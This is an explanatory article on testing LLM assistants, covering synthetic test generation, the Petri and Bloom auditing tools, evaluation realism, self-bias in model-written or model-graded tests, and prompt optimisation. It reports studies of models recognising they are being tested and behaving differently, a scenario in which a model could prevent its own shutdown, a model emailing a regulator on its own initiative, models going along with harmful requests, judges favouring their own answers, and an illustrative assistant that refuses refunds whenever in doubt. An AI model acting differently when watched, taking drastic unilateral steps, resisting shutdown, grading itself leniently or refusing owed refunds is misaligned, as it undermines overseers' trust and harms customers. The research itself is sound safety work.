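A team can also decide in advance what its tests should cover. A how-to article on HackerNoon illustrates the method with an assistant that helps doctors write appeals to health insurers. The team lists the ways requests differ, such as the insurer, the patient's age, the complexity of the case and the state. A language model then writes a natural request for each combination of values. Five insurers, three age groups, four levels of complexity and ten states give 600 combinations.

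The structure is needed because a model told only to write 50 requests tends to repeat similar situations and phrasing. Combining every value with every other guarantees rare cases, but it also produces impossible or very unlikely ones. The article's examples include a two-year-old with metastatic lung cancer and depression, and a child covered by Medicare. Medicare is a US programme mainly for older people, although it does cover some children with kidney failure. Someone who knows the field therefore needs to check which combinations to remove.

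A language model can propose plausible combinations instead, though it tends to choose common ones. It can also produce odd ones. Even when told to keep the cases realistic, the model in the article proposed an 18-year-old with metastatic lung cancer.

For the shoe shop, three dimensions might be enough to start with:

- time since delivery: 10, 30, 31 or 45 days
- payment: one card, two cards or a gift card
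- whether the customer mentions the delivery date

These give 24 combinations, and a simple rule can determine the correct outcome for each. Orders delivered up to 30 days ago qualify for a refund to the original form of payment. The generator only has to write the customer's message, so it can't miscount the days. Twelve of the tests call for a refund, so they would also catch an assistant that refuses whenever it is unsure.

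The HackerNoon article recommends giving the generator one failure mode at a time, with details from the error analysis. For example, an instruction could explain that the assistant should use the insurer database but sometimes searches the web and finds outdated drug requirements. "Use reliable sources" would be too vague. The article reports no measurements. It also advises teams to keep reading real traces, because users combine requests in ways that a generator won't produce.

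### Testing behaviour that has no single right answer

Suppose the shop wants to know whether its assistant pressures hesitant customers into buying. There is no reference answer to compare with, and the behaviour may appear only after several messages. Such tests need a scenario, someone to play the customer, and a judge with a description of the behaviour.

Petri, which Anthropic released in October 2025, uses language models to run tests and score the results. A person writes a seed instruction that describes the situation to test. An auditor model then plays the user, makes up the results of any tools the target model calls, and can go back to an earlier point in the conversation to try a different approach. A judge model scores the transcript for many kinds of behaviour, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Anthropic says it has used Petri in the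 safety assessment of every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5.

Petri 3.0 came out in May 2026, the same month Anthropic handed the project to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit that evaluates AI (Mitchell, *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs*, 2026). The new version lets users adjust the auditor and the target separately, and connects Petri to another tool, Bloom.

Petri looks for unexpected behaviour across many situations, while Bloom measures how often one known behaviour occurs. Bloom has four stages (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025). One model studies a description of the behaviour and any examples, then devises scenarios that might bring it out. Another model acts out each scenario with the target model, and a judge scores every transcript from 1 to 10. The main result is usually the share of transcripts that score at least 7.

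Gupta and colleagues tested Bloom by instructing Claude models to behave in ten odd ways, such as flattering users or defending inanimate objects, and hiding the instructions from Bloom. Bloom distinguished nine of the ten altered models from the same models without the instructions. The exception was the model told to promote itself, because the ordinary model did so about as often. This is good evidence that Bloom can detect strong, deliberate differences, though natural ones may be smaller.

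The tool's developers also labelled 40 transcripts by hand and compared their scores with those of several judge models. They used Spearman correlation, which is 1 when two raters rank the transcripts in exactly the same order. Claude Opus 4.1 scored 0.86 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.75. These results are encouraging, but the sample is small, the developers did the labelling themselves, and they had refined the judge's prompt using mistakes by these same models.

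The evidence for Petri's judge is weaker. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues, 2026) compared the judge's scores with human labels on 65 transcripts, but only for whether the target model had said it might be in a test. A judge that scored only this quality matched the human labels more closely than Petri's default judge, which scores everything at once. The paper did not check its scores for concerning behaviour against human labels.

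*Audit tools of the trade* (2026) measured agreement between three judge models on Petri audits using Krippendorff's alpha, which is similar to kappa but handles several raters and ranked scores. Alpha was 0.63 for going along with harmful requests, 0.69 for reward hacking (getting a good score by cheating) and 0.75 for sycophancy. GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 ranked the transcripts similarly, with correlations of about 0.9, and both agreed less with MiniMax M2.5. As Beesetty's study showed, agreement between models doesn't guarantee that people would agree with them.

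The selection effect applies to these tools too. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) warns that the scores are mainly useful for comparing models, because their absolute size depends on the largely arbitrary number of seed instructions that could bring out a given behaviour.

Results also depend on which model plays the user. One of the quirky models in Gupta and colleagues' study grew more cheerful as a conversation went on. It scored about 6 points higher than the ordinary model when Opus 4.1 played the user, but only 1 point higher when GPT-5 did. Rankings can also change with the settings. When Gupta and colleagues varied how much the evaluating model reasoned, Sonnet 4.5 remained the model least biased towards itself, but the order of the other models changed considerably.

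### When models recognise a test

The scenario an auditor invents can contain clues that it isn't real, such as inconsistent tool results or an obvious opportunity to misbehave. A target model that notices these clues may behave better than it would with real users. Gupta and colleagues often saw signs of this in newer Claude models.

The simplest way to measure the problem is to count how often a model's output mentions that it may be in a test, but a model could suspect this without mentioning it. Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026), in *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, therefore had a judge model compare one transcript from an audit with one from real use and pick the one that looked more realistic. The realism win rate is how often the judge picks the audit. It would be about 50% if the judge couldn't tell the two apart.

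In audits where the target had to fix code but one test was impossible to pass, the win rate was 4.6%. It rose to 32.8% when the auditor could use real system prompts, tool definitions and code. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did not cheat significantly more or less often in the more realistic audits. This is mildly reassuring, but Kissane and colleagues note that a model might change its behaviour only when it is almost certain that it is in a real situation.

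Some situations look like tests however well an auditor presents them. In a scenario where the target could prevent its own shutdown, the win rate stayed near zero with real materials alone. Rewriting the scenario raised it to 15.0%, and adding the materials to the rewritten version raised it to 19.3%. The judge also treated real conversations as possible tests when people had made harmful requests in them.

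Dish, an add-on for Petri, runs the target inside the scaffold it would have in real use. Meridian Labs explains that the target then sees the scaffold's own system prompt and tool definitions, and the auditor interacts with it as a human user would. When Ahlqvist and colleagues tested Dish on coding tasks, it raised the realism win rate from 9% to 21% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, but the rate for four other models was still no more than 3%.

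They also tried having the auditor revise each message before sending it. A copy of the target model criticised drafts that looked artificial and picked the most realistic version. In their main experiment, revision raised the win rate from 10% to 26% for Sonnet 4.6 and from 1% to 6% for GPT-5.5. Each target model acted as its own judge, so differences between the models partly reflect how well each one spots a test.

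Making a test more realistic can make it less relevant to the behaviour it was meant to measure. With GPT-5.5 as the target, a score for how closely the audits followed their seed instructions fell from 0.88 to 0.73 on a scale from 0 to 1. Ahlqvist and colleagues traced this drop to GPT-5.5's criticisms. Only about 9% of them took the audit's purpose into account, compared with 49% of Claude Opus 4.8's.

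A similar problem arose when Anthropic revised Petri's seed instructions and added a filter for implausible auditor messages. Together, the two changes reduced signs of test awareness in Claude models by a median of 47.3%. Several target models also took fewer drastic actions on their own initiative. After reading the transcripts, Anthropic thought the likely reason was that the opportunities for such actions had become less obvious and some models had missed them. A lower score in a more realistic test can therefore mean that the model didn't notice the situation, rather than that it handled it well.

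More realistic audits can also reveal different failures. In Ahlqvist and colleagues' standard audits, GPT-5.5's worst behaviour was often a drastic step such as emailing a regulator, usually after it was bluntly told to ignore wrongdoing and nobody else was available to help. The realistic audits didn't create that situation, and GPT-5.5's score for concerning behaviour fell. Sonnet 4.6's score rose because it was more willing to go along with harmful requests when they came up gradually in routine work.

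## Bias when a model writes or grades its own tests

A test's author, its grader and the model being tested are independent if a mistake or preference in one does not make the others more likely to share it. They are not independent when one model does all three jobs. Three different models may not be independent either, because they can learn the same mistakes from similar training data.

Suppose model A wrote the faulty late-return test described earlier, which counts 30 days as 31 and so expects a refusal. If the shop's assistant also runs on A, it may make the same counting mistake, refuse the refund and pass, in which case the test favors the model that wrote it.

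A grader can also prefer its own output. If the shop asks A which of two replies is more helpful, and A wrote one of them, A may choose its own because of the style, even if the test is sound. Different models can make the same mistake. If A writes the date test, B answers it and C grades the answer, all three may count 31 days, and their agreement hides the error.

Self-bias is the advantage a model gets on tests it wrote or graded itself. The term covers tests that favor the model that wrote them and graders that favor their own output, but not mistakes that different models share.

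### Three models that each ranked themselves first

Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves*, had Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4 each write and grade a translation test. In the main experiments, the models translated into English from Bemba, Aymara, Luo and Kurdish, which have relatively little text to train on. Each model wrote 200 texts per language, following prompts that varied the topic, length and style. All three models translated every text, and the model that wrote it scored the translations from 1 to 6.

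Xu and colleagues converted the scores for each text into ranks, with 1 as the best, and averaged them. They define self-bias as

bias(m) = r(m, m) − average of r(m, o) over the other models o

where r(m, o) is the average rank of model m's translations on the benchmark that model o wrote and graded. A negative number means that a model ranks itself better than the others rank it. These are the averages over the four languages:

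| Translations by | Gemini's benchmark | GPT's benchmark | Claude's benchmark | Self-bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 1.222 | 1.509 | 1.457 | −0.261 |
| GPT | 1.525 | 1.222 | 1.506 | −0.294 |
| Claude | 1.564 | 1.782 | 1.123 | −0.550 |

For Gemini, the calculation is 1.222 − (1.509 + 1.457) / 2 = 1.222 − 1.483 = −0.261.

Each model ranked first on the translation benchmark it wrote. Claude's lead on its own benchmark was the largest of the three, but Claude came last on the other two.

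The size of each bias is less certain than the pattern, because the other models' rankings are biased too. Suppose models A, B and C translate equally well. A gives all three translations the same score, so they tie for rank 1, while B and C each rank their own translation first and the other two joint second. A's self-bias is then 1 − 2 = −1, even though A did not favour its own translation. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that they measure preference relative to other models, not against the true quality of the translations.

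### How much comes from the texts and how much from the grading

Xu and colleagues isolated the effect of the texts by replacing the grader with MetricX-QE, a separate program that scores translations. To isolate the effect of grading, they had the models grade translations of human-written texts from the FLORES-200 benchmark.

| What the model did | Gemini | GPT | Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrote the texts | −0.124 | −0.239 | −0.093 |
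| Graded the translations | −0.302 | −0.443 | −0.303 |
| Did both | −0.261 | −0.294 | −0.550 |

Self-bias increased for all three models when they graded translations of their own texts. The bias from the texts alone was about 48% of the combined figure for Gemini, 81% for GPT and 17% for Claude. The remainder is not a clean measure of grading bias, since for Gemini and GPT grading alone produced more bias than doing both jobs. The grading experiment used different texts, so the two separate results don't sum to the combined figure.

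Xu and colleagues think the texts favour the models that wrote them because a model that writes a language poorly relies on a narrow set of phrases, which it can translate better than other models. Each model's texts were more similar to its own texts on other topics than to the other models' texts, even though the models were prompted for variety. The texts also had a narrower range of words than human-written texts. In 22.3% of Gemini's texts and 5.8% of GPT's, some four-word sequence occurred over and over.

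One of Gemini's Aymara texts, about mobile phones, repeated a single word dozens of times. Gemini's translation left out the repetition and produced a normal English paragraph. But the advantage Gemini gained from such omissions was usually small. The repetition remained in 90.4% of Gemini's translations of its own faulty Aymara texts, compared with 94.2% of GPT's and Claude's translations of them. Claude wrote no repetitive texts and still had the largest combined self-bias, so repetition explains at most part of the bias.

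### Where self-bias is small

When the models wrote their texts in English and translated them into Bemba or Aymara, self-bias never exceeded 0.15 in either direction. The three models' English texts were all varied, and to the same degree, which fits the proposed explanation. Self-bias was also tiny for Chinese to English, but almost all of those translations scored close to the maximum, which left little room for bias to appear.

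Xu and colleagues also had the models write and grade open-ended questions for chatbots. They describe the bias as near zero in English and Korean, which is true of Gemini and Claude but not of GPT. GPT's self-bias was −0.205 in English and −0.218 in Bemba, so writing in a familiar language did not help it much.

Large differences in quality can outweigh the bias. The three models' benchmarks all ranked three weaker models, Gemma 3 27B, Mistral Large and Qwen3 32B, in the same order. Self-bias matters most when the candidates are close in quality, which is often when someone needs a test to choose between them.

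### Silencer and the wrong answer key

In *SILENCER*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) studied tests with an answer key, which need no judge to assess quality. They divide a model's accuracy by the average accuracy of a group of reference models to adjust for test difficulty. Self-bias is this ratio on the model's own test minus the ratio on a human-made one, so a positive number means the model has an advantage on its own test. For example, if a model scores 66% on its own test and the reference models average 60%, its ratio is 1.10. If the model and the reference group both score 50% on the human-made test, its ratio there is 1.00 and its self-bias is 0.10.

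Seven models had an average self-bias of 0.103 on maths and 0.058 on language understanding. To find the causes, Yuan and colleagues changed one part of a test at a time by having each model reword human-written questions, choose the subjects of the questions, or supply the answer key for human-written questions. Wrong answers in the key accounted for 67% of the bias in maths and 80% in language understanding, far more than wording or subject matter. A model that makes a mistake while writing the key tends to repeat it while taking the test, as in the example of the miscounted days.

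Silencer, a method for reducing this bias, has several models write tests. The models share ideas for topics, reword one another's questions, and revise their answer keys after seeing the other models' answers. Silencer then pools the questions and gives more weight to models whose tests produce results similar to the pool's. Across all experiments, self-bias fell from 0.113 to 0.009, and the correlation between models' scores on the generated tests and on human-made ones rose from 0.655 to 0.833. The process used about 30% more tokens.

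Most of the reduction in self-bias came from pooling. In one maths experiment, sharing topics, rewording and revising the answer keys reduced self-bias only from 0.121 to 0.100. Simple pooling then cut it to 0.022, and weighting the authors cut it to 0.014. The drop from pooling is probably mostly dilution, since each of the seven models in the pool wrote only about a seventh of the questions.

Diluting the bias in a pooled test makes it fairer, but not necessarily more accurate. In maths, revising the answer keys raised the share that OpenAI's o3-mini judged correct from 87.7% to 89.2%. More than a tenth were still judged wrong, even though the pooled test hardly favoured any model.

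### Judges that prefer their own answers

Open-ended questions have no answer key, so the result depends on the judge. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight recent models answer 620 questions from practising doctors. Each model then ranked all eight answers to each question without knowing which model wrote each one. For every answer, the researchers compared the rank from the model that wrote it with the average rank from the other seven.

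All eight models favoured their own answers, by an average of 1.22 places. The effect ranged from 0.32 places for Qwen 3.8 27B to 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol. It was about the same without a rubric (1.26), and revealing who wrote each answer reduced it slightly, from 1.24 to 1.15 on the same questions. The judges were probably responding to something in the answers, such as style or the kind of evidence they cite, which hiding the writers' names doesn't change. Doctors have not finished reviewing the answers, so nobody knows yet whose rankings are closer to expert opinion.

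Counting how often a model chose its own answer would have been a misleading measure of bias, because the count also depends on how good the model's answers are. Claude Opus 5 ranked its own answers above 99.4% of the competing ones, but the other judges also usually put them first. By those judges' standards, it ranked its answers 0.97 places too high. Qwen 3.5 122B preferred its own answers only 30.2% of the time because they were weak, yet it still ranked them 0.73 places too high.

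Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, found the same problem with a common measure of preference for related models. The measure made Qwen look strongly biased and Yi almost unbiased, mainly because Qwen's answers were better. When they compared how different judges treated the same model's answers, Qwen and Yi were equally biased. No judge saw its own text, but judges from all four model families still favored related models by 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points. So replacing a judge with a smaller or newer model from the same company may not remove the bias.

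Familiarity may explain part of the family effect. Each word of a related model's answer was about twice as predictable to the judges as a word from a model in another family. Controlling for predictability reduced the effect by 61%, although this doesn't prove that familiarity caused it. The judges were older open-weight models, and they also chose a different winner in 55.4% of pairs when the order of the answers changed.

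Models often favour their own family when grading, but some studies have found smaller effects or none. *CSWBench* (2026), which tests creative writing that mixes languages, found that GPT-5.6 Sol favoured itself and other GPT models about equally, relative to human ratings. Correcting for this didn't change the models' ranking. *CAREBench* (2026), on child safety, found that judges were modestly more lenient towards models from their own family. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) found no family preference after subtracting human scores.

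### Different models, same mistakes

Combining several judges should cancel out some of their preferences if those preferences differ, but it can't cancel out mistakes the judges share. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models share more errors when they come from the same developer, have the same base architecture, or are individually more accurate. Better models may therefore be less able to catch one another's mistakes.

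In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a multiple-choice question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one of the models was right on 98.4% of questions, but the vote did not always pick its answer. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. The correlation between human forecasters' errors is typically between 0.1 and 0.3.

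Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, calculates how many independent judges a panel is worth:

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

A panel of k judges whose errors have an average correlation of φ is worth k / (1 + (k − 1)φ) independent votes. If φ is 0, every judge counts in full, and if φ is 1, the whole panel counts as one judge. Kohli had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and used the majority view of 100 people as the correct answer. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.391, so the panel was worth 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 votes. Adding more judges with the same correlation could never raise this above about 2.6.

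The panel was right 72.0% of the time, while its members averaged about 67.5% and the best of them reached 71.8%. So a panel is a reasonable choice for a team that doesn't know which judge is best, but the team could do about as well by labelling some cases and choosing one good judge. Even when all nine judges agreed, they were wrong on 9.1% of items. People often disagree on this task too, so some of these errors may be defensible readings. But on another task, choosing the better of two responses, nine judges were again worth only about two.

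### Which remedies work

Diversity filters have a modest effect on self-bias. Xu and colleagues took the 50 texts from each set of 200 that were least like the model's other texts. With the separate scoring program, these showed less self-bias than the 50 most similar texts for all three models. A comparison with 50 random texts is more useful for deciding whether to add a filter. When the models also did the grading, Gemini's self-bias went from −0.342 with the random texts to −0.250 with the least similar ones. Claude's went from −0.616 to −0.600, and GPT's got slightly worse, from −0.256 to −0.265.

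Human-written inputs remove the advantage a model gets from its own texts, but the FLORES results show that the grading bias persists. Mixing model families reduces biases that differ between families. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) found that a committee of five judges from different families had less self-preference than its members and was at least as accurate, though some bias remained. Kohli's results suggest why a committee can do little about errors that all the families make.

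Tests work best when their answers don't depend on a model's opinion. In *SemVerBench* (2026), several models proposed questions about which versions of a software package satisfy a given rule, and ordinary programs worked out the answers. No model did significantly better on questions from its own family, and Gemini did about 14 points worse on questions from its own. *DevBench* (2026) had GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3 write coding tests, which went through validation and human review. It found no significant advantage for models on tests written by their own family, and models ranked in nearly the same order on all three sets of tests.

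The writing style of the model that writes a test seems to matter little when structured data determines the correct answers. *Synthetic Hospital* (2026) used a Kimi model to write patient records from such data. When GPT rewrote the records from the same data, the ranking of models hardly changed. This fits Silencer's finding that wrong answer keys cause much more self-bias than wording does.

In raw comparisons of this kind, a model family can seem biased for or against itself just because its questions are easier or harder than other families'. In *BenchBench*, Zheng, Luo and colleagues (2026) had models answer computer science questions written by their own and other families. GPT models scored 2.6 points higher on GPT's questions than on the others, while Claude models scored 9.1 points lower on Claude's.

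A language model can favor its own work even when it judges by a criterion that code could check. Pombal and colleagues gave model judges code and asked whether it would pass particular tests. When the code had failed, GPT-5 was about 20 times as likely to wrongly pass its own code as code from unrelated models. Strong models make subtler mistakes, which explains some of the gap, but the ratio was still between 7 and 15 in most comparisons of similar difficulty. These errors were rare, since GPT-5 was right 97% of the time overall, and running the code would have avoided them.

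### Testing one product

The shoe shop wants to know where its one assistant fails and whether a change has helped, not how different models rank. If the tests, the judge and the underlying model stay the same, a steady bias largely cancels out. A judge that wrongly passes 5 conversations in every 100, both before and after a change, still gives the right difference between the two versions.

The bias no longer cancels if the shop changes the underlying model. Suppose the assistant moves from model A to model B, and its pass rate rises from 84% to 90% when B is the judge but falls from 88% to 87% when A is the judge. The apparent improvement may come mostly from the choice of judge, and the shop would need human labels or a check of the refunds table to find out whether the assistant improved.

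Tests that the shop kept because the old assistant failed them also give the new assistant an advantage. *M-GATE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark, selected questions that fooled a panel of models, which could cause a similar effect. To check, it rescored each model family using only questions that had qualified without that family's results. The relative change was small for OpenAI and Google models. The shop could check similarly by comparing the old and new assistants on tests written directly from its returns policy.

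For a single product, shared mistakes are probably a bigger risk than favouritism. If the assistant, the generator and the judge all miscount the days, customers will lose refunds they are owed and the tests will still pass, so reading the failed tests won't reveal the mistake. Someone has to check a sample of the passed tests as well, or use code to count the days.

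## Suggesting and checking prompt fixes

A language model can propose a change to a prompt within seconds of receiving a few failed traces, but checking whether the change helps takes longer. A plausible edit can fix nothing, or it can fix those failures and cause new ones.

### Three edits to one prompt

Suppose the shoe shop's prompt contains the line "We accept returns within 30 days of delivery", and the assistant has refunded old boots in ten recorded conversations. A model suggests three possible additions. The shop tries each on the ten conversations, then on a held-out set of 100 test cases that played no part in writing or choosing the edits. Half of the held-out cases are late returns and half are valid ones. The number of correct results might be:

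| Addition to the prompt | Observed failures (10) | Held-out late returns (50) | Held-out valid returns (50) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 30 | 48 |
| "Follow the returns policy carefully." | 1 | 31 | 48 |
| "Refuse a refund whenever you are in doubt." | 10 | 49 | 29 |
| "Before any refund, look up the delivery date and count the days." | 9 | 46 | 48 |

Telling the assistant to be careful changes almost nothing, because it already had the policy but wasn't checking dates. Telling it to refuse when in doubt fixes all ten observed failures, so a team that looked only at those would wrongly choose this edit. On the held-out cases, the assistant then gets 19 more late returns right but 19 more valid returns wrong, so the total correct stays at 78. Only the instruction to look up the date improves the held-out result, from 78 to 94, without harming customers who are owed a refund.

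### Criticise, edit, score and repeat

Prompt optimisation is an automated search for a prompt that scores higher on a set of test cases. Pryzant, Iter and colleagues (2023), in *Automatic Prompt Optimization with "Gradient Descent" and Beam Search*, introduced the cycle that many later tools follow. Their method, ProTeGi, has these steps:

1. Run the current prompt on 64 training examples and collect the errors.
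2. Show a language model four errors at a time and ask for four reasons why the prompt could have led to them.
3. Have the model rewrite the prompt once for each reason, then paraphrase each rewrite twice.
4. Score a sample of the new prompts, spending more runs on the promising ones.
5. Keep the best four prompts and repeat, for six rounds.

Pryzant and colleagues tested ProTeGi on four yes-or-no tasks, such as detecting hate speech, with 50 development and 150 test examples for each. On average, it beat the starting prompt by 15.3% and beat a search that only paraphrased prompts by 3.9%. They took the best test score among the final prompts, so the results look slightly better than what a user would get. Test scores peaked after about three rounds.

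Some of the criticisms were misguided. One task was to detect jailbreaks, meaning attempts to get around a model's safety rules. When the model missed a question about child grooming "for my school project", its criticism was that the prompt focused too narrowly on jailbreaks. It then rewrote the prompt to detect messages related to child grooming, which is a different task.

### How GEPA keeps partly successful prompts

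*GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) extended the cycle to systems with several prompts, such as one that writes a search query and another that answers from the results. GEPA picks a prompt to improve and runs the system on a small batch of training cases. A language model then receives the traces, the scores and any written feedback, such as a compiler's error messages, and writes a new version of the prompt. If the new version does better on the same batch, GEPA runs it on a larger validation set and adds it to a pool of candidates. After a set number of runs, GEPA returns the candidate with the best average score on the validation set.

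The main difference from ProTeGi is how GEPA chooses what to improve next. Suppose the shop has three candidate prompts and four validation cases:

| Candidate | Late return | Valid return | Two-card refund | Address change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | pass | pass | fail | pass |
| B | fail | pass | pass | fail |
| C | pass | pass | fail | fail |

GEPA uses Pareto selection, which finds the best candidates for each case separately. It drops C, because A does at least as well on every case and better on the address change. A is then among the best on three cases and B on two, so GEPA continues from A with probability 3/5 and from B with probability 2/5. A search that always continued from the candidate with the best average would choose A here, even though B solved the two-card refund. On four tasks with the small model Qwen3 8B, Pareto selection raised the average score by 12.4 points, compared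 with 6.1 for always choosing the best candidate and 5.1 for keeping the top four.

Across six tasks, GEPA raised GPT-4.1 Mini's average score from 53.0 to 65.2 and Qwen3 8B's from 45.2 to 54.9. GPT-4.1 Mini's score rose from 38 to 69 on HotpotQA, where the system must combine facts from several documents, but only from 47.8 to 52.7 on a test of following detailed instructions.

GEPA's search on Qwen3 8B took between 1,839 and 7,051 rollouts, where a rollout is one graded run of the system. Reinforcement learning, which changes the model's parameters instead of its prompt, used 24,000 rollouts and reached an average score of 48.9. GEPA used most of its rollouts for validation and needed only 79 to 737 training rollouts to reach its best prompts.

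Several methods from 2026 try to reduce the computation this takes or give the model better evidence. *Explore More, Validate Less* generates new versions of a prompt after a light check and leaves full validation until the pool is complete. *ESPO* first groups the errors into three to seven patterns and uses about 39% as many tokens as GEPA for reflection. *Error Taxonomy-Guided Prompt Optimization* adds advice for each chosen error category to the prompt, with a wrong and a right example. *Contrastive Reflection for Iterative Prompt Optimization* pairs failures with similar successes, much as ProbeLLM does when naming clusters, to show the model what an edit has to preserve.

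GEPA can also merge two candidates by taking different prompts from each. *When Does GEPA Merge Help?* (2026) measured the average change in validation score per step on five tasks and two models. Rewriting a prompt after reading failures did better than merging in all ten comparisons.

### Does the diagnosis explain the gain?

These methods assume that criticising failures leads the search to better prompts. But a search that tries many prompts and keeps the best could find better ones even if the criticisms were wrong.

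Ma, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Are Large Language Models Good Prompt Optimizers?*, found early evidence for this. They used GPT-4 to improve prompts for GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 2 70B. On many tasks, rewording prompts without information about errors worked about as well as reflecting on the errors. When they gave GPT-4 fake errors, made by flipping Llama's answers, results were similar on three of four tasks and slightly worse on the fourth. In a counting task, GPT-4 kept warning that the model might not count "a" or "an" as one, even when the prompt already covered this. From the second round on, more than half of its criticisms repeated earlier ones.

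The criticisms were still useful at times. When Ma, Wang and colleagues reworded prompts from the first two rounds of criticism, the results usually beat the best rewording of the original prompts. GPT-4 had added something helpful, but finding wording that the target model would follow often took several attempts.

Melcer, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Textual Gradients are a Flawed Metaphor for Automatic Prompt Optimization*, tried the same idea with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They put wrong reference answers into the feedback and found no significant loss of accuracy on three tasks. They attribute this to the edits, most of which concern answer format or general habits, such as reasoning step by step, that don't depend on any one question.

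One of their best prompts contained the false statement that the logic puzzles in the task always have definite answers, when the right answer is occasionally "unknown". The statement raised the score because Claude had been answering "unknown" far too often. It came from a model acting as critic, which had mislabeled one of the puzzles as having a definite solution.

Melcer and colleagues also examined why it helps to test a new prompt before adopting it. When they generated one new prompt per step, testing it first was not significantly better than adopting it automatically. When they generated five per step, testing them and keeping the best did help. In that experiment, the benefit came mainly from having more prompts to choose from. Their results on wrong reference answers are less certain for the searches that tested prompts first, because five runs per setting would usually be too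 few to detect even a large effect.

A newer comparison, *What Should the Reflector See?* (Zhou and Cheng, 2026), found more benefit from reading failures, though mostly on one task. Qwen3.5-9B both wrote the prompts and answered the questions. Prompts written from failures alone gained 8.0 points on average over five datasets. Prompts written without any examples, but tested on a few before full validation, gained 4.5. Most of the difference came from LiveBench-Math, where the gains were 33.7 points with failures and 12.2 without. On the other four datasets, the averages were 1.5 points with failures and 2.5 without. Each figure comes from a single search per dataset, so the small differences could easily change in another run.

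### Searching over the whole scaffold

Reading failures seems to matter more when the search can change code as well as prompts. In *Meta-Harness*, Lee, Nair and colleagues (2026) had the coding agent Claude Code, running Opus 4.6, rewrite the scaffold around a fixed model. The agent could change how the scaffold builds prompts, retrieves documents and stores memories. It chose what to read from a folder containing the code, scores and traces of every earlier attempt. In the most demanding setting, it read a median of 82 files before each new proposal. A typical search tested about 60 scaffolds and took a few hours.

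On three text classification datasets, the best scaffold scored 48.6%, compared with 40.9% for the best human design. Nearly all the gain came from predicting criminal charges and diagnosing diseases, and the scaffold did slightly worse on a chemistry task. It also had the best average on nine datasets that the search had never used (73.1% against 70.2%), which is good evidence that it hadn't just adapted to the original three.

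Lee and colleagues then limited what the agent, Claude Code, could read. The median scaffold scored 34.6% when the agent had only the code and scores, 34.9% when it also had summaries of the traces, and 50.0% when it had the traces themselves. This is much stronger evidence for the value of diagnosis than the prompt studies provide. To see how a decision about memory affected later steps, the agent may have needed details of the run that a summary could easily leave out.

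In one search, the agent's first two attempts both did worse than the starting scaffold. Both included the same rewritten prompt, so the agent tested the other changes without it to separate their effect from the prompt's. This is a simple form of the method described earlier, in which one thing is changed before a rerun.

The result on TerminalBench-2, a benchmark of command-line tasks, is weaker evidence of general improvement. With Opus 4.6, the new scaffold passed 76.4% of tasks, while a strong starting scaffold passed 74.7%. But Lee and colleagues used the same 89 tasks to search for the new scaffold and to score it. They checked its code for task-specific text, which can reveal memorised answers but not whether the scaffold scored higher by luck.

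### How luck picks a winner

Suppose ten prompts each have a true accuracy of 80%, and the shop tests them on 50 cases. The standard error, which is the typical size of the chance variation in one score, is

√(0.8 × 0.2 / 50) = 0.0566, or about 5.7 percentage points

The highest of ten independent scores is, on average, about 1.54 standard errors above the true value. That is 1.54 × 5.66 = 8.7 points, so the top-scoring prompt will appear about 89% accurate even though it is no better than the others. With 500 cases, the gap would be 2.8 points. In practice the gap is usually smaller, because the prompts tend to fail on the same difficult cases and their scores rise and fall together.

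Giummarra, Baglieri and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps*, estimated this effect for real searches. They ran GEPA and SkillOpt, which edits a document of written instructions and accepts an edit only if the validation score rises. To find out how much luck alone would produce, they took the actual differences between the old and new results on each case, removed the average gain, randomly flipped the signs and kept the best of as many simulated candidates as the search had tried. These are the results for DeepSeek V4 Flash, in points:

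| Search | Candidates | Validation cases | Validation gain | Typical gain by luck | Held-out gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GEPA, HotpotQA | 9 | 100 | 1.3 | 2.6 | −0.8 |
| SkillOpt, HotpotQA | 20 | 100 | 0.8 | 5.9 | −6.2 |
| SkillOpt, MATH-500 | 20 | 50 | 6.0 | 6.2 | 0.4 |
| GEPA, MATH-500 | 3 | 100 | 6.0 | 1.9 | 4.4 |

SkillOpt and GEPA had the same validation gain on MATH-500, but SkillOpt had made 20 attempts on half as many cases, and almost none of its gain carried over to held-out cases. Even a large validation gain can fail to carry over. With Qwen3.8-27B, SkillOpt raised the validation score on HotpotQA from 0.620 to 0.776, but the held-out score fell by 3.2 points.

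Neither method improved HotpotQA scores on either model, although GEPA had its greatest success with GPT-4.1 Mini on HotpotQA. The tasks were different, since the original system had to search for its documents, whereas Giummarra and colleagues supplied them. Newer models also do well on this version with a one-line prompt, which leaves less room for a better prompt to help.

With a small training set, the model may write rules that apply only to the cases it has seen. In *MAGE* (2026), GEPA had 30 training examples, and its prompts scored 34.0% on a small test set, compared with 62.4% for the original prompt. *Do Agent Optimizers Compound?* (2026) describes a prompt for a command-line agent that grew from 5 lines to 103 and then 195. The added text consisted of named lessons about particular tasks, and the prompt did worse on new tasks.

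### Paired tests, held-out sets and regression tests

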